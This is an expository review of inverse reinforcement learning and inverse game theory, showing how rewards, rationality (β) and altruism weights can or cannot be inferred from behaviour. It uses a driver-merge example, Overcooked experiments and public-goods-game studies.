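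The reward is identifiable up to a constant in one case, where the game is zero-sum and the reward is a sum of two terms that each depend on only one player's action. The second condition excludes most of what makes the merge interesting, because it would make going worth the same to A whether or not B goes. That is true only if c is −1, which makes a collision as good as getting through first.

Freihaut and Ramponi also bound how much data an observer needs. They measure error by how much an agent could gain, under the true reward, by departing from the policies derived from the inferred reward. For QRE, the bound grows in proportion to 1/Δ⁴, where Δ is the probability of the rarest action, so halving Δ multiplies the bound by 16. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by about 12,000. They also assume the observer can try any joint action in any state, which is rarely possible with people.

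### High stakes or consistent choices

The logit rule depends only on the product of β and the rewards, so doubling every payoff at the merge and halving β leaves A's choices unchanged, whoever A meets. No amount of data on those choices could distinguish the original payoffs and β from the rescaled ones.

Fixing the gain at 1 removes this freedom, but A's record against B still fits both a cost of 0.88 with β = 4 and a cost of 0.26 with β = 2.

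Watching A with other drivers can settle the matter. Suppose A also meets a more cautious group who yield 80% of the time, and goes in 92.4% of those meetings. The two records give

β·(1 − 0.4(1 + c)) = ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 0.99,

β·(1 − 0.2(1 + c)) = ln(0.924/0.076) ≈ 2.50.

Doubling the second equation and subtracting the first leaves β ≈ 4, and then c ≈ 0.88. (Observing people in several groups can also help to recover altruism.)

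The estimates of β and c are sensitive to sampling error. After 400 meetings with the cautious group, the margin of error on the 92.4% is about 2.6 points. If the true rate were 90%, β would be 3.4 and c would be 0.77, while at 95% they would be 4.9 and 0.99. The method also assumes that A knows how often each group yields and is equally consistent with both.

### Zero-sum games with a known β

The strongest results are for zero-sum games, and the merge is not zero-sum. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that two players in such a game follow a QRE with a β that the observer knows, and that the payoff is a weighted sum of known features.

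A penalty kick is a simple example. Suppose the kicker's payoff is θ₁ if the goalkeeper dives the wrong way, plus θ₂ if the kicker shoots to the right, his stronger side. The kicker shoots right 60% of the time, and the goalkeeper dives to that side 70% of the time. Taking logarithms of the choice probabilities turns the equilibrium conditions into linear equations:

θ₂ − 0.4θ₁ = ln(0.60/0.40)/β for the kicker,

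0.2θ₁ = ln(0.70/0.30)/β for the goalkeeper.

With β = 4, θ₁ is about 1.06 and θ₂ about 0.53. The goalkeeper's choices are evidence about the kicker's payoffs only because the game is zero-sum.

In general, players with m and n actions give m + n − 2 equations. Liao and colleagues prove that behaviour determines the d weights exactly when the matrix of coefficients has rank d, meaning that d of the equations are independent. Their method counts how often each action occurs, puts these frequencies into the equations, and solves for the weights by least squares. The squared error in the payoffs shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of observations.

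The rank condition can fail even in the penalty example. If θ₂ is 0, both players choose sides at random whatever θ₁ is, and the goalkeeper's equation becomes 0 = 0. Watching more kicks would never reveal whether the players care a lot about scoring or hardly at all.

In such cases Liao and colleagues return a set of weights instead of a single estimate. The set contains all weights, up to a chosen size limit, that satisfy the estimated equations within a tolerance. With a suitable tolerance, it contains the whole feasible set with high probability, and the Hausdorff distance between the two sets shrinks at a rate of 1/√N. This distance is the farthest that any member of either set lies from the nearest member of the other. For the kicker, the returned set would confine θ₂ to values near 0 but allow θ₁ to be anything up to the limit.

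The method can be extended to Markov games by applying the equations to Q, which includes future rewards, and then using the Bellman equations to recover the immediate reward. This requires Q to be a weighted sum of known features. The rank condition then rules out shaping. Shaping raises or lowers the value of every action in a state equally, so features that could represent such a shift would leave some weights undetermined.

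### Estimating β and the reward together

An observer seldom knows β in advance. If β is unknown in the penalty example, the equations determine only βθ₁ ≈ 4.24 and βθ₂ ≈ 2.10, so the ratio of the weights is identifiable but their size isn't. In *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) resolve this by assuming that the observer knows the length of the weight vector, √(θ₁² + θ₂² + …). They prove that behaviour then determines both β and the weights if and only if the rank condition is met and at least one player favours some actions over others.

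1. Count how often each player takes each action.
2. Use least squares to estimate β times each weight.
3. Divide by whatever β gives the weights the assumed length.

If the weight vector in the penalty example has length 1, β is about 4.7 and the weights are 0.90 and 0.44. Virk and colleagues prove that the errors in 1/β and in the weights shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations, so halving the errors takes four times as much data. Their simulations closely matched this rate.

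They also compared the method with the one that takes β as known, using random games with ten actions per player, five features, 10,000 observations and a true β of 0.5.

| Method | β | Average error in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | Estimated | 0.124 |
| Known β | 0.5 (correct) | 0.140 |
| Known β | 1 | 0.503 |
| Known β | 0.25 | 1.045 |

The blind method is given the true length of the weights instead of the true β, so it still relies on outside knowledge, even though it seems to do better than the method given β. The large errors in the last two rows are almost entirely errors of scale. Doubling β halves every weight, which alone produces an error of 0.5 when the true length is 1, and halving β doubles every weight, for an error of 1. The relative importance of the features would be about as accurate as in the second row.

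Virk and colleagues confirm that assuming the wrong length for the weights does little harm to the estimated ratios. When they assumed anything from a tenth to ten times the true length, the error in the direction of the weights stayed low. The estimates are therefore still useful for learning how one person trades off speed against safety, but less useful for comparing people. Giving everyone's weights a length of 1 assumes that everyone cares equally strongly overall, and that assumption can't be tested from behaviour under the logit rule.

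### Without a model of the noise

Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, make no assumption about how noise arises. They estimate each player's action frequencies from the observed behaviour, then find every pair of payoff tables under which those frequencies are a Nash equilibrium, or close to one.

They prove that this can require unlimited data for exact equilibria. Suppose that A never goes when meeting a certain kind of driver. Going could then be worse than yielding by any amount. But if A goes even once in a million meetings, an exact Nash equilibrium requires A to be indifferent between going and yielding. Records of these two behaviours are nearly impossible to tell apart, but the behaviours imply very different feasible sets.

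The problem becomes manageable if every action a player uses has at least some minimum probability. If that minimum is 1%, for instance, about 300 observations give at least a 95% chance of seeing a given action that the player uses. Once the observer knows which actions the players use, the number of observations needed for an error of at most ε grows in proportion to n/ε², where n is the number of actions.

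The other option is to allow each player to lose up to α compared with a best response, the same kind of limit that produced the ranges for A's collision cost. The amount of data needed is then proportional to n/(ε²α), so a smaller α requires more data. Barbara and colleagues prove that no method can improve on these rates by more than constant or logarithmic factors when ε is small.

The rates describe how quickly the estimated set approaches the true feasible set, which can still be as wide as the ranges for A's cost.

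### How mistakes can reveal more

As the merge showed earlier, a perfectly rational A reveals only which action is better, while a noisy A also reveals by how much.

An observer who could control how often B goes would rely less on A's mistakes. A perfectly rational A with a collision cost of 0.88 would switch from going to yielding once B went more than 53% of the time. Ten trials, each halving the interval in which this threshold could lie, would locate it to within about a tenth of a percentage point. In larger games, however, the number of trials needed can grow exponentially with the number of actions.

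Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, prove that noise removes this difficulty. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds. The leader wants to learn the follower's payoffs and can choose which policies to try. If the follower obeys the logit rule with a known β, and the leader can see the follower's exact choice probabilities, the leader can learn the payoffs from m policies, where m is the number of leader actions, however many actions the follower has.

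The proof compares the number of equations with the number of unknowns. If the follower has n actions, each policy the leader tries gives n − 1 equations, one for the difference in expected payoff between each other action and a reference action. There are m(n − 1) unknowns, n − 1 payoff differences for each of the leader's m actions, because adding a constant to all the follower's payoffs for a given leader action doesn't affect the follower's choice. So m policies provide enough equations, as long as none is a linear combination of the others. The same reasoning applies to the two groups of drivers at the merge. B has two actions, and two different rates of going gave two equations. Because the gain was already fixed at 1, the extra equation could determine β.

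In practice the leader sees individual actions, not probabilities. The number of observations Wu and colleagues then require is proportional to

m·log(mn/δ) / (ρε²),

where ε is the allowed error, δ the allowed chance of failure, and ρ a number that depends on how rational the follower is. For typical people they expect ρ to be about 1/n. Too little noise is a problem here, since the leader has to see the worse actions often enough to estimate their frequency. With β = 40, A would yield to B's group only about once in 20,000 meetings.

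They give an example of why the worse actions matter. A follower has two actions, worth 0.9 and 1 to him whatever the leader does. A perfectly rational follower always takes the second, so the leader chooses the action that then pays her 1.1 rather than the one that pays 0.9. If the follower takes the first instead, her choice pays −99, while the other would pay 100. With β = 7.6, the follower takes the first action 32% of the time, so the leader's choice earns her about −31 on average, while the other would earn about 33.

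The β value of 7.6 comes from experiments with people, and Wu and colleagues cite other experiments that put β between 4 and 16 for payoffs between 0 and 1. The method takes β as known, so using 16 when the true value is 4 would make every inferred payoff difference a quarter of its real size.

### Learning only what strategy requires

The leader may not need to recover the follower's reward fully. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) sets a weaker goal called strategic identifiability. The leader finds the policy that would be best if the inferred reward were correct, then uses it with the real follower. Error is measured by how much reward the leader loses compared with the best policy for the follower's true reward. Mistakes in the inferred reward therefore don't count as error if they leave the leader's decision unchanged.

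Even this goal can be impossible for a passive observer. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, however many responses to one fixed leader policy the observer sees, no method can guarantee with probability above one half that the leader's loss will be below a certain positive amount.

Suppose that in the merge, β is 4 and A has met only drivers who go 40% of the time. A gain of 1 with a collision cost of 0.88 fits A's record, and so does a gain of 0.5 with a cost of 0.13. The operator of a self-driving car is considering programming it always to go, and A would know this. A would then go in only 3% of meetings in the first case, but in 37% in the second. If the operator earns 1 when A yields and loses 5 in a collision, the plan is worth about 0.83 per meeting in the first case and −1.24 in the second, and the operator can't tell from A's record which to expect.

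As a solution, Bergerault and colleagues propose that the leader choose informative policies. They again assume a logit follower with known β and rewards that are a weighted sum of d known features.

1. Try a planned selection of policies to get a rough first estimate of the weights.
2. Find the policy whose responses should reduce the remaining uncertainty most, given the current estimate.
3. Use that policy once and observe the follower's action.
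4. Re-estimate the weights by maximum likelihood and return to step 2.

After K rounds of steps 2 to 4, the leader's loss is at most proportional to d/√K, ignoring logarithmic factors. There is also a proof that no method can make the loss shrink faster than 1/√K in every game. The guarantee holds only if the first step is long enough, and the required length grows roughly as e^(2βS), where S is the largest size the weights can have. With S = 1, going from β = 4 to β = 8 multiplies this factor by about 3,000, so nearly rational followers require a much longer first step. The method can run with a shorter first step, but without the same guarantee.

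Bergerault and colleagues tested the method on a simulated conservation problem in which rangers choose patrols and poachers respond. It roughly matched or beat every alternative, including methods that learned from equilibrium behaviour supplied in advance. Extending it to games that unfold over time remains an open problem.

Under the weaker goal, the trade-off between β and the scale of rewards is harmless, because the leader can predict the follower's response to any policy from the product of the two. That is enough for rangers who want to anticipate poachers, but not for someone who wants to help A. Two drivers with the same product respond identically, though one may care far more about the outcome and choose less consistently.

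### What the proofs take for granted

All these guarantees assume that the model of reasoning is correct. In the earlier case, A's true collision cost is 2.76, but A believes other drivers go half as often as they do. Adding the record with the cautious group wouldn't expose the error. The two equations would again give β = 4 and c = 0.88, an answer that is unique but less than a third of the true cost.

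Most of the simulated tests wouldn't expose it either. Virk and colleagues generated random games with players in exact QRE, and the poachers that Bergerault and colleagues simulated also followed the assumed response rule. Wu and colleagues report that their method held up in artificial games even when followers departed from the logit rule, which is a harder test. But those followers were responding to a policy that the leader had announced, whereas a driver at a merge has to guess what the other driver will do and may guess wrong.

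## What do these methods show about how much people care for others?

So far, both drivers in the merge example have cared only about their own payoffs. If driver A is selfish, chooses with β = 4 and correctly expects B to go in 40% of meetings, then A going in 73% of them implies a collision cost of 0.88. But A may sometimes yield out of consideration for B. An observer can allow for this with an altruism weight w, which measures how much A counts B's reward relative to A's own. If w is 0, A is selfish, and if w is 0.5, B's reward counts half as much as A's. If w is negative, A would give something up to make B worse off.

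When B goes and A goes too, B loses c_B instead of gaining 1, so A's choice makes B worse off by 1 + c_B. B goes with probability q, so the value of going to A is now

1 − q(1 + c_A) − w·q(1 + c_B).

Suppose that B is selfish and has a collision cost of 0.51. A's record then requires

c_A + 1.51w ≈ 0.88.

This equation fits a selfish driver (cost 0.88), a driver who yields mostly for B's sake (w = 0.5, cost 0.12), and a spiteful driver (w = −0.5, cost 1.63).

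Watching A among more cautious drivers doesn't help the observer tell the three accounts apart if those drivers mind a collision as much as B does. If they go in 20% of meetings, all three accounts predict that A goes in 92%, because A's risk and the harm to the other driver shrink in the same proportion. The observer needs to see A with people who want something different. Suppose A also meets drivers who go in 20% of meetings but have a collision cost of 2, perhaps because they have children in the car, and A knows this. A selfish A would still go 92% of the time, while an A with w = 0.5 would go 87% of the time. If the observer sees 87%, the second equation is c_A + 3w ≈ 1.62, and solving it with the first gives w ≈ 0.5 and c_A ≈ 0.12. But with 400 of these meetings, sampling error alone would leave w uncertain by about 0.25 in either direction.

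### Watching people in different groups

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, extend this idea to Markov games. They separate each person's intrinsic reward, rᵢ, which is what the person wants for themselves, from the reward that the person acts on:

Rᵢ(s, a) = rᵢ(s, aᵢ) + (wᵢ/(n − 1))·Σ rₖ(s, aₖ).

Here n is the number of people playing, and the sum runs over everyone except person i, so w applies to the others' average reward. The game is zero-sum if everyone has w = −1, while if everyone has w = n − 1, they act as a team because they all pursue the same total reward.

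The model makes three simplifying assumptions. The first is that people know one another's intrinsic rewards, as friends or colleagues might. Otherwise, their behaviour would change as they got to know each other. The second is that each person is equally altruistic towards everybody. The third is that an intrinsic reward depends only on the situation and the person's own action, so modelling the merge would require a second step in which "collided" is a state.

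Even an observer who knew everyone's w couldn't recover the intrinsic rewards from one group's behaviour, because of reward shaping. In the earlier example, an extra 9 for taking a road cancelled out a discounted loss of 9 at the junction, because the road always led there. Suppose A travels with someone who blocks the road half the time. The expected loss falls to 4.5, so the altered reward makes taking the road worth 4.5 more than it is under the true reward. If A is no keener on the road with this companion, the observer can rule out the altered reward.

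Villin and Dimitrakakis turn this into a condition on pairs of groups. For each action, let T be the matrix of probabilities of moving between states when the person takes that action and the rest of the group follow their policies. The observer computes I − γT for every action in both groups and puts the results into one matrix, with a block of columns for each group. With |S| states, this matrix's highest possible rank is 2|S| − 1. When it reaches that rank, the only shaping that fits both groups is a shift that is the same in every state.

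The condition has different consequences depending on whom the observer has seen:

- If one selfish person appears in two suitable groups, the observer can recover that person's intrinsic reward up to a constant.
- If the person isn't selfish, shifts that vary between states can remain, because the others' rewards are also uncertain.
- If everyone appears in two suitable groups, the observer can recover all the intrinsic rewards up to a constant, and every w exactly.

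The last result holds even when the observer starts with no knowledge of w. Raising A's weight would make A respond more to what the others want. Changing A's intrinsic reward can't offset this, because the change would have to be different in each group. Shrinking the others' rewards can't offset it either, because the smaller rewards would no longer fit the others' own behaviour.

Three people playing in pairs are enough for this if each plays with both of the others. In the merge example, that gives six frequencies for six unknowns: a collision cost and an altruism weight for each driver. However, having as many equations as unknowns doesn't guarantee a single solution.

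The theorem doesn't state one exception. If the others' intrinsic rewards are the same whatever happens, A's concern for them can't affect what A does, so w can't be inferred from any group.

A more serious limitation is that w compares A's reward with B's, and an observer can't put the two rewards on the same scale from behaviour alone. Doubling all of B's rewards and halving B's β would leave B's choices unchanged, but B would have twice as much at stake, so A's behaviour would imply a w of 0.25 instead of 0.5. Villin and Dimitrakakis avoid this problem by assuming that everyone has the same β, and their theorem also assumes that β is known. Using the wrong value of β doesn't affect w if everyone does have the same β, because it rescales all the intrinsic rewards together. But if some people are more consistent than others, an observer who assumes they aren't will mistake consistency for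 strength of feeling, and so misjudge how much others care about them.

### Two Bayesian methods

In practice the observer can't choose the groups freely and may be unable to check the rank condition. Villin and Dimitrakakis therefore use Bayesian inference. Their prior makes all altruism weights in a given range equally likely, gives more probability to intrinsic rewards near zero, and spreads β over a range of values.

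The paper's direct method assumes that people play a quantal response equilibrium (QRE). For each candidate set of rewards and weights, the program computes the equilibrium in every group and calculates the probability of the recorded actions under that equilibrium. This is slow, and it relies on the paper's claim that a QRE is always unique, which the merge contradicts.

The second method doesn't assume that people play a QRE.

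1. For each group, use the recorded actions to draw a sample of policies that the group could plausibly have been following.
2. For each candidate set of rewards and weights, measure how far those policies are from good play. Call this the gap.
3. Make the candidate's plausibility proportional to its prior probability times exp(−k × gap), where a larger k means a stricter belief that people play well. Average over the sampled policies and over β, and multiply the results for all the groups.

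The gap has two versions. The first is the most that any person could gain by switching to a best response, including a bonus for randomness. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a person's policy and the logit response to the others' policies, summed over states, for the person whose policy fits worst. The second takes much less computation because the program only has to evaluate the current policies.

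Villin and Dimitrakakis describe this method as free of restrictive assumptions about rationality, which is only partly true. The gap still measures distance from near-optimal play, and in the version that needs less computation, it is zero exactly when the policies form a QRE. They also say it is unclear whether either gap captures human irrationality. At the merge, the gap that needs less computation would be zero for every pair of values satisfying c_A + 1.51w ≈ 0.88, so with one group the answer would depend on the prior.

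### Tests with simulated agents

In the main test, four simulated agents played randomly generated games in the four possible groups of three. Each game had 512 states and five actions. Villin and Dimitrakakis gave every method 200 recordings of 1,000 steps each. If a method could use recordings from more than one group, they divided the 200 equally among the groups. They also adapted two earlier methods, MAMQL and MA-AIRL, to include an altruism weight, and supplied them with the true β. The table shows the squared error in the inferred weights, scaled so that random guessing scores 1.

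| Method | Four groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| Policies first, logit-response gap | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Policies first, best-response gap | 0.392 | 1.431 |
| Direct | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| MAMQL | not tested | 0.855 |
| MA-AIRL | not tested | 3.313 |

The second method did much better when it had data from several groups. With the logit-response gap, using only one group also multiplied the error in the intrinsic rewards by about seven. The direct method did surprisingly well with one group, which in theory isn't enough. Its prior may have helped, since it favours rewards near zero and the true rewards were all 0 or 1. In four-player games it was less reliable and got worse as the number of recordings grew.

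Another test shows why separating the two parts of the reward matters. Villin and Dimitrakakis simulated a small kitchen based on the game Overcooked, with three chefs who work in pairs. One chef wanted to deliver meals, another to cook, and the third to do both. All three were selfish or slightly spiteful, with altruism weights between −0.25 and 0. The researchers used each method to infer what the chefs wanted, then replaced one chef with an AI partner that used the inferred rewards with a new altruism weight they chose. They compared the remaining chef's welfare with what it would have been if the partner had known the true rewards.

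| Method | Error in altruism weights | Error in the remaining chef's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Policies first, three pairs | 0.008 | 0.025 |
| Policies first, one pair | 0.076 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL, one pair | 0.080 | 0.450 |
| Copying the recorded behaviour | not applicable | 0.548 |

With three pairs, the partner could be made helpful even though every example it had learned from was selfish or worse. With MAMQL's rewards, increasing the partner's altruism didn't make the other chef better off and sometimes made things worse. Making a partner more altruistic can do more harm if it has the wrong model of what the other person wants.

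The demonstrators in both tests were programs playing a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) with a constant altruism weight, so the tests assess the inference method but not whether the model describes people accurately. People's altruism may not be constant. They may be kinder to a colleague than to a stranger, and how others treat them may change how kind they are.

### Passing onions to a stranger

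Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, used another version of Overcooked to infer rewards from how people played. They recruited 300 US adults, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino. Earlier research had described Latino culture in the United States as more collectivist, so they expected the Latino participants to help more.

Each player had one side of a kitchen and scored 10 points for every three-onion soup delivered, in rounds of 60 seconds. In the first round, participants worked on the left, close to their onion store, while the player on the right had a much longer walk. Participants could leave an onion on a counter between the two sides for the other player to use, but this took time away from their own soups. The other player was a bot, although participants didn't know that, and it called for help whenever it passed the counter empty-handed.

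In the first round, White participants shared an average of 0.14 onions per soup they delivered and Latino participants shared 0.24, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.001). In the second round, participants moved to the harder side, where a randomly chosen half received onions from the bot. When they returned to the easier side for the third round, those who had received help shared significantly more than in the first round, and the others shared about as much as before. The difference between the two cultural groups was significant only in the first round.

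Oliveira and colleagues inferred rewards from the first round. They extracted 2,958 short sequences, each starting when a participant picked up an onion and ending when they put it in their own pot or on the shared counter. The participant shared in 476 sequences, or 16%. The reward was a neural network that took 18 numbers describing the situation, such as the player's position relative to the stove and whether the other player had an onion. They fitted it with maximum-entropy IRL.

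1. Start with a random reward network.
2. Use reinforcement learning to find a policy that does well under that reward.
3. Compare how often this policy visits each state with how often the participants did.
4. Adjust the network to raise the reward of states that the policy visits too rarely, and lower it for states that it visits too often.
5. Return to step 2.

They learned separate rewards for the White participants, the Latino participants, the sequences that ended in sharing and those that didn't. They then divided each reward's average along sharing sequences by its average along cooking sequences. This ratio was lowest for the reward learned from non-sharing sequences, then the White participants' reward, then the Latino participants', and highest for the reward learned from sharing sequences. If an onion in the player's own pot is worth 1, the other player having an onion was worth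 0.08 in the White participants' reward and 0.27 in the Latino participants'.

These two numbers are not quite altruism weights, though they resemble them. Villin and Dimitrakakis infer what each person wants from that person's own behaviour. Oliveira and colleagues decided in advance that having an onion is good for the partner, and the bot's behaviour couldn't confirm or contradict this because their method treats the bot as part of the kitchen. The method also doesn't model what participants expected, so it can't distinguish someone who shared in the hope of getting help later from someone who simply wanted to help.

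### Does the learned reward carry over?

Oliveira and colleagues applied the learned rewards to six new kitchen layouts without further training. In three of them sharing took fewer steps than cooking, in two it took more, and in one it took about the same. In every layout, the ratio was higher for the reward learned from Latino participants than for the one learned from White participants.

The researchers also tried a task in which a program decides at each step whether to keep its money or give one unit to a poorer agent. Both have random expenses, but the program receives a much larger salary. The researchers reused the learned numbers by hand, replacing "has an onion" with "has money". The program then received a reward of 1 for having money itself, a reward of either 0.08 or 0.27 for the other agent having any money, and a penalty of 1 whenever its own balance reached zero. It gave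 more often when the reward for the other agent having money was 0.27.

This result is unsurprising, because a program that puts a higher value on the other agent having money has more reason to give. The tests show that the reward can be reused in new situations, but they compare the programs with each other, not with people in those situations. Oliveira and colleagues suggest having Latino and White participants play the donation game to see whether they differ as the programs do. They cite a study of Maasai men in East Africa, who played a standard trust game differently when the experimenter framed it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. If framing can change how people play, a number learned from a game with onions may not apply to a game with money.

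The inferred rewards also describe groups, not individuals. The standard deviation of sharing was 0.28 among Latino participants and 0.21 among White participants, larger than the average in both groups. Since sharing can't be negative, many people must have shared little or nothing while a few shared a lot. Based on the reported test statistic, cultural group explained only about 4% of the variance in first-round sharing. A system that assumed each user had their group's average reward would be wrong about most users.

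Even the 4% may not all be due to culture. Women made up 78% of the White participants and 52% of the Latino participants, and Oliveira and colleagues say that gender and political leaning also influenced behaviour. They paid everyone the same amount whatever their score, so sharing lost a participant points but no money. They acknowledge that this may have widened the difference between the groups.

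### Contributing to a shared fund

The public goods game makes the price of helping explicit. Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analysed 50,390 decisions by 2,938 participants in repeated games of this kind. In each round, every player receives an endowment e and decides how much of it, gᵢ, to put into a shared fund. Player i then earns

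e − gᵢ + μ·Σ gⱼ,

where the sum covers all players, including i. The multiplier μ is below 1, so contributing always loses the contributor money, but the group as a whole gains as long as μ times the number of players is above 1.

Suppose four players each have 20 and μ is 0.4. If all of them contribute everything, each earns 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. A player who keeps everything while the other three contribute everything earns 44.

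Each unit contributed loses the contributor 0.6 and earns each of the others 0.4. To a player with altruism weight w, contributing a unit is therefore worth

0.4w − 0.6,

so the player should contribute everything if w is above 1.5 and nothing if it is below. What the others contribute makes no difference. Yet most people's willingness to contribute does depend on the others. Hausladen and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of experiments that asked people how much they would contribute for various contributions by the rest of the group. It classified 61.3% of people as conditional cooperators, whose contributions depend on those of others, and 19.2% as free riders. A constant altruism weight can't describe the first group.

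Now consider a selfish player who believes that each unit they contribute will lead the others to contribute x more units between them. To this player, contributing a unit is worth 0.4(1 + x) − 1, which is

0.4x − 0.6.

This is the same formula with x in place of w. If more rounds follow, the belief may be correct, because people who see generosity may respond with more of it, and contributing is then a strategy. If there is only one round and everyone decides at the same time, the belief is a mistake. An observer who sees only the contributions can't tell an altruist with w = 2 from a strategist or a confused player with x = 2.

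### People who keep switching

Earlier attempts to sort players into types had left between 18.5% and 32% of them in a category such as "confused" or "other". Hausladen and colleagues wanted to explain these players too, so they first grouped people by the shape of their contributions over time, using a measure of distance called dynamic time warping. If one player stops contributing in round 4 and another in round 7, a round-by-round comparison makes them look different. Dynamic time warping stretches or compresses the two records until similar moments line up, so it treats the players as alike. The comparison includes both a player's own contributions and the average contribution of the rest of the group.

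In games of ten rounds, this produced six groups:

- Persistent free riders contribute little throughout.
- Switchers alternate between high and low contributions, often from one round to the next.
- Threshold switchers contribute nearly everything at first, then stop abruptly and don't resume.
- Gradual decliners start high and contribute less over time, with most giving up near the end.
- Unconditional cooperators keep contributing even when others don't.
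- Consistent cooperators keep contributing in groups where others do too.

Hausladen and colleagues judged these groups cleaner and easier to interpret than those from three established methods. A round-by-round measure had split the threshold switchers across several groups according to when they stopped. The six groups changed little when they repeated the analysis on random samples of 80% of the players. But the groups account for only 29.5% of the variation between players' records, and 27% of players are closer to another group than to their own.

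Hausladen and colleagues next used inverse Q-learning, which assumes that a player learns the value of each contribution from experience and estimates the reward that best explains the recorded play. The player's action is their own contribution, and the state is what the others contributed. Each player could have more than one reward function, called an intention, and switch between them from round to round with fixed probabilities. The program estimates how likely each intention is in each round. They settled on two intentions, one cooperative and one not.

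The evidence for the second intention is mixed. Going from one intention to two gave the largest improvement in predicting held-out data. But it also raised the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, by 75.2. A lower score is normally better, so by this measure one intention would have been enough. The researchers chose two because each further intention raised the score even more.

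They then defined Switchers by three conditions: little correlation between a player's intentions in successive rounds, a more than 35% chance of switching in each round, and frequent reversals of the intention that looked more likely. The groups that met all three conditions contained 628 players, 21.4% of the total. These players made up 41% of players in games of seven rounds, 34% in games of ten, 10% in games of twenty and none in games of thirty.

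Switchers' behaviour could be noise, which a model with a single reward and a low β could largely reproduce, although Hausladen and colleagues conclude that Switchers are experimenting with strategies. Switchers changed intention with a probability of between 39% and 48% per round, close to the 50% expected if they had tossed a coin before every round. Their contributions also hardly followed those of the other players, with a correlation of 0.14 compared with 0.41 for everyone else.

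The decline in longer games may mean that people settle on a strategy as they gain experience, as the researchers suggest. But the short and long games come from different experiments, which may have differed in other ways. A direct check would be to compare the first seven rounds of the thirty-round games with the seven-round games. If experience explains the decline, about as many players should switch in both.

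The paper's practical advice is to be patient with people who stop cooperating, since many will start again. This could be sensible even if they switch at random. But if Switchers barely respond to others, patience won't bring them back any sooner and would help only by not provoking everyone else.

### Kindness or confusion?

These methods don't establish why people contribute. Hausladen and colleagues treat the other players' contributions as part of the environment, much as Oliveira and colleagues treat the bot. The "cooperative" intention in Hausladen and colleagues' work is a reward for contributing in certain situations, and it could reflect concern for others, a plan to keep the group cooperating or a misunderstanding of the rules. Villin and Dimitrakakis model how people respond to one another, but they assume everyone understands the game, and they have no human data.

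Experimenters try to tell the three explanations apart by changing the game. The table shows what each explanation predicts if the computer players follow a fixed program and participants know that nobody else benefits from their contributions.

| Reason for contributing | One round with other people | Playing with computers |
|---|---|---|
| Kindness | Contributes | Doesn't contribute |
| Strategy | Doesn't contribute | Doesn't contribute |
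| Confusion | Contributes | Contributes |

*Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* favors confusion as the explanation for why people contribute. The experiment varied whether participants could see their own payoffs and whether they could see others' contributions. Contributions fell most when people could see their payoffs, whether or not they could also see what others contributed. One would expect this if selfish people were learning that contributing loses them money. Most participants also misunderstood the payoffs, as shown either by how they played with computers or by their answers to direct questions, and more than half said they were trying to make as much money as possible for themselves.

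Guangrong Wang and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion. They required participants to answer a quiz about the incentives correctly before playing, and afterwards found that only 2.5% in one study and 4% in another misunderstood the game. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) dispute this in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*. In the second study, 74% of participants still gave the wrong answer to a question from an earlier experiment, which asked whether the contribution that earns a player the most depends on what the others contribute. It doesn't, because each unit contributed loses the player money whatever the others do. Strømland and colleagues point out that people may get this wrong because they think their choice can influence the others within the same round, the belief that x represents.

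Wang and colleagues found no significant link between wrong answers to this question and how people behaved, but Strømland and colleagues note that with 72 participants they had little chance of detecting one. A 2017 study with 2,042 participants did find a link, and about 40% of its participants answered a question like Wang's incorrectly even after passing a quiz. Fosgaard and Wengström, who co-wrote the 2017 study, also object in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior* (2024) that Wang and colleagues can't credit their more thorough quiz with reducing confusion, because they didn't run a comparison group with fewer questions and less feedback.

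*Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* supports Wang's side. Only 2.8% of its participants said they hadn't fully understood the task, and excluding them didn't change the results. The contributions also didn't look random. Both findings are weak evidence against confusion, because people who misunderstand a game often don't realise it, and a shared misunderstanding would bias their choices in a way that needn't look random.

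That study's main finding, that raising μ didn't lead people to contribute more, is harder to explain. In a group of four, an altruist should contribute if w is above (1 − μ)/μ. This threshold falls from 1.5 to about 0.67 as μ rises from 0.4 to 0.6, so more people should find contributing worthwhile. The same holds for a selfish player with a mistaken belief, since x has to pass the same threshold. People who contribute the same amount however much it helps the others may be following a norm or a habit instead.

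An inference method could at least avoid counting mistaken beliefs as kindness if researchers measured those beliefs. Before each decision, researchers could ask each participant how much they expect the others to contribute if the participant gives nothing, and how much if the participant gives everything. The difference between the two answers estimates x. The observer could then attribute to w only the contributions that x doesn't explain.

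## How far can an inferred reward be trusted as an account of human values?

Asking people what they expect of others would help to separate kindness from mistaken beliefs, but researchers would still have to check the inferred reward. The purpose determines how strict that check must be. Skalse and Abate point out that a reward used to imitate someone only has to produce good imitation, while a reward used to learn what the person wants has to match their actual preferences.

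### What each kind of test can show

| Test | What success supports | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering known rewards from simulated agents | The method works if its model of reasoning is true | People reason differently |
| Predicting held-out behaviour | The model fits people in similar situations | A wrong reward that makes up for a wrong belief |
| Reproducing whole interactions | The modelled people also respond to each other realistically | The same kind of compensation |
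| Predicting behaviour in new situations | Reward and beliefs are each right, if the new situation changes only one of them | People acting on a motive they would disown |
| Agreement with what people say on reflection | The person endorses the reward | An answer shaped by the wording of the question |

The second row matters most in practice because researchers can nearly always run that test. Driver A from the earlier example has a true collision cost of 2.76 but assumes B goes half as often as B really does. The observer who infers a cost of 0.88 still correctly predicts that A will go in 73% of future meetings with B.

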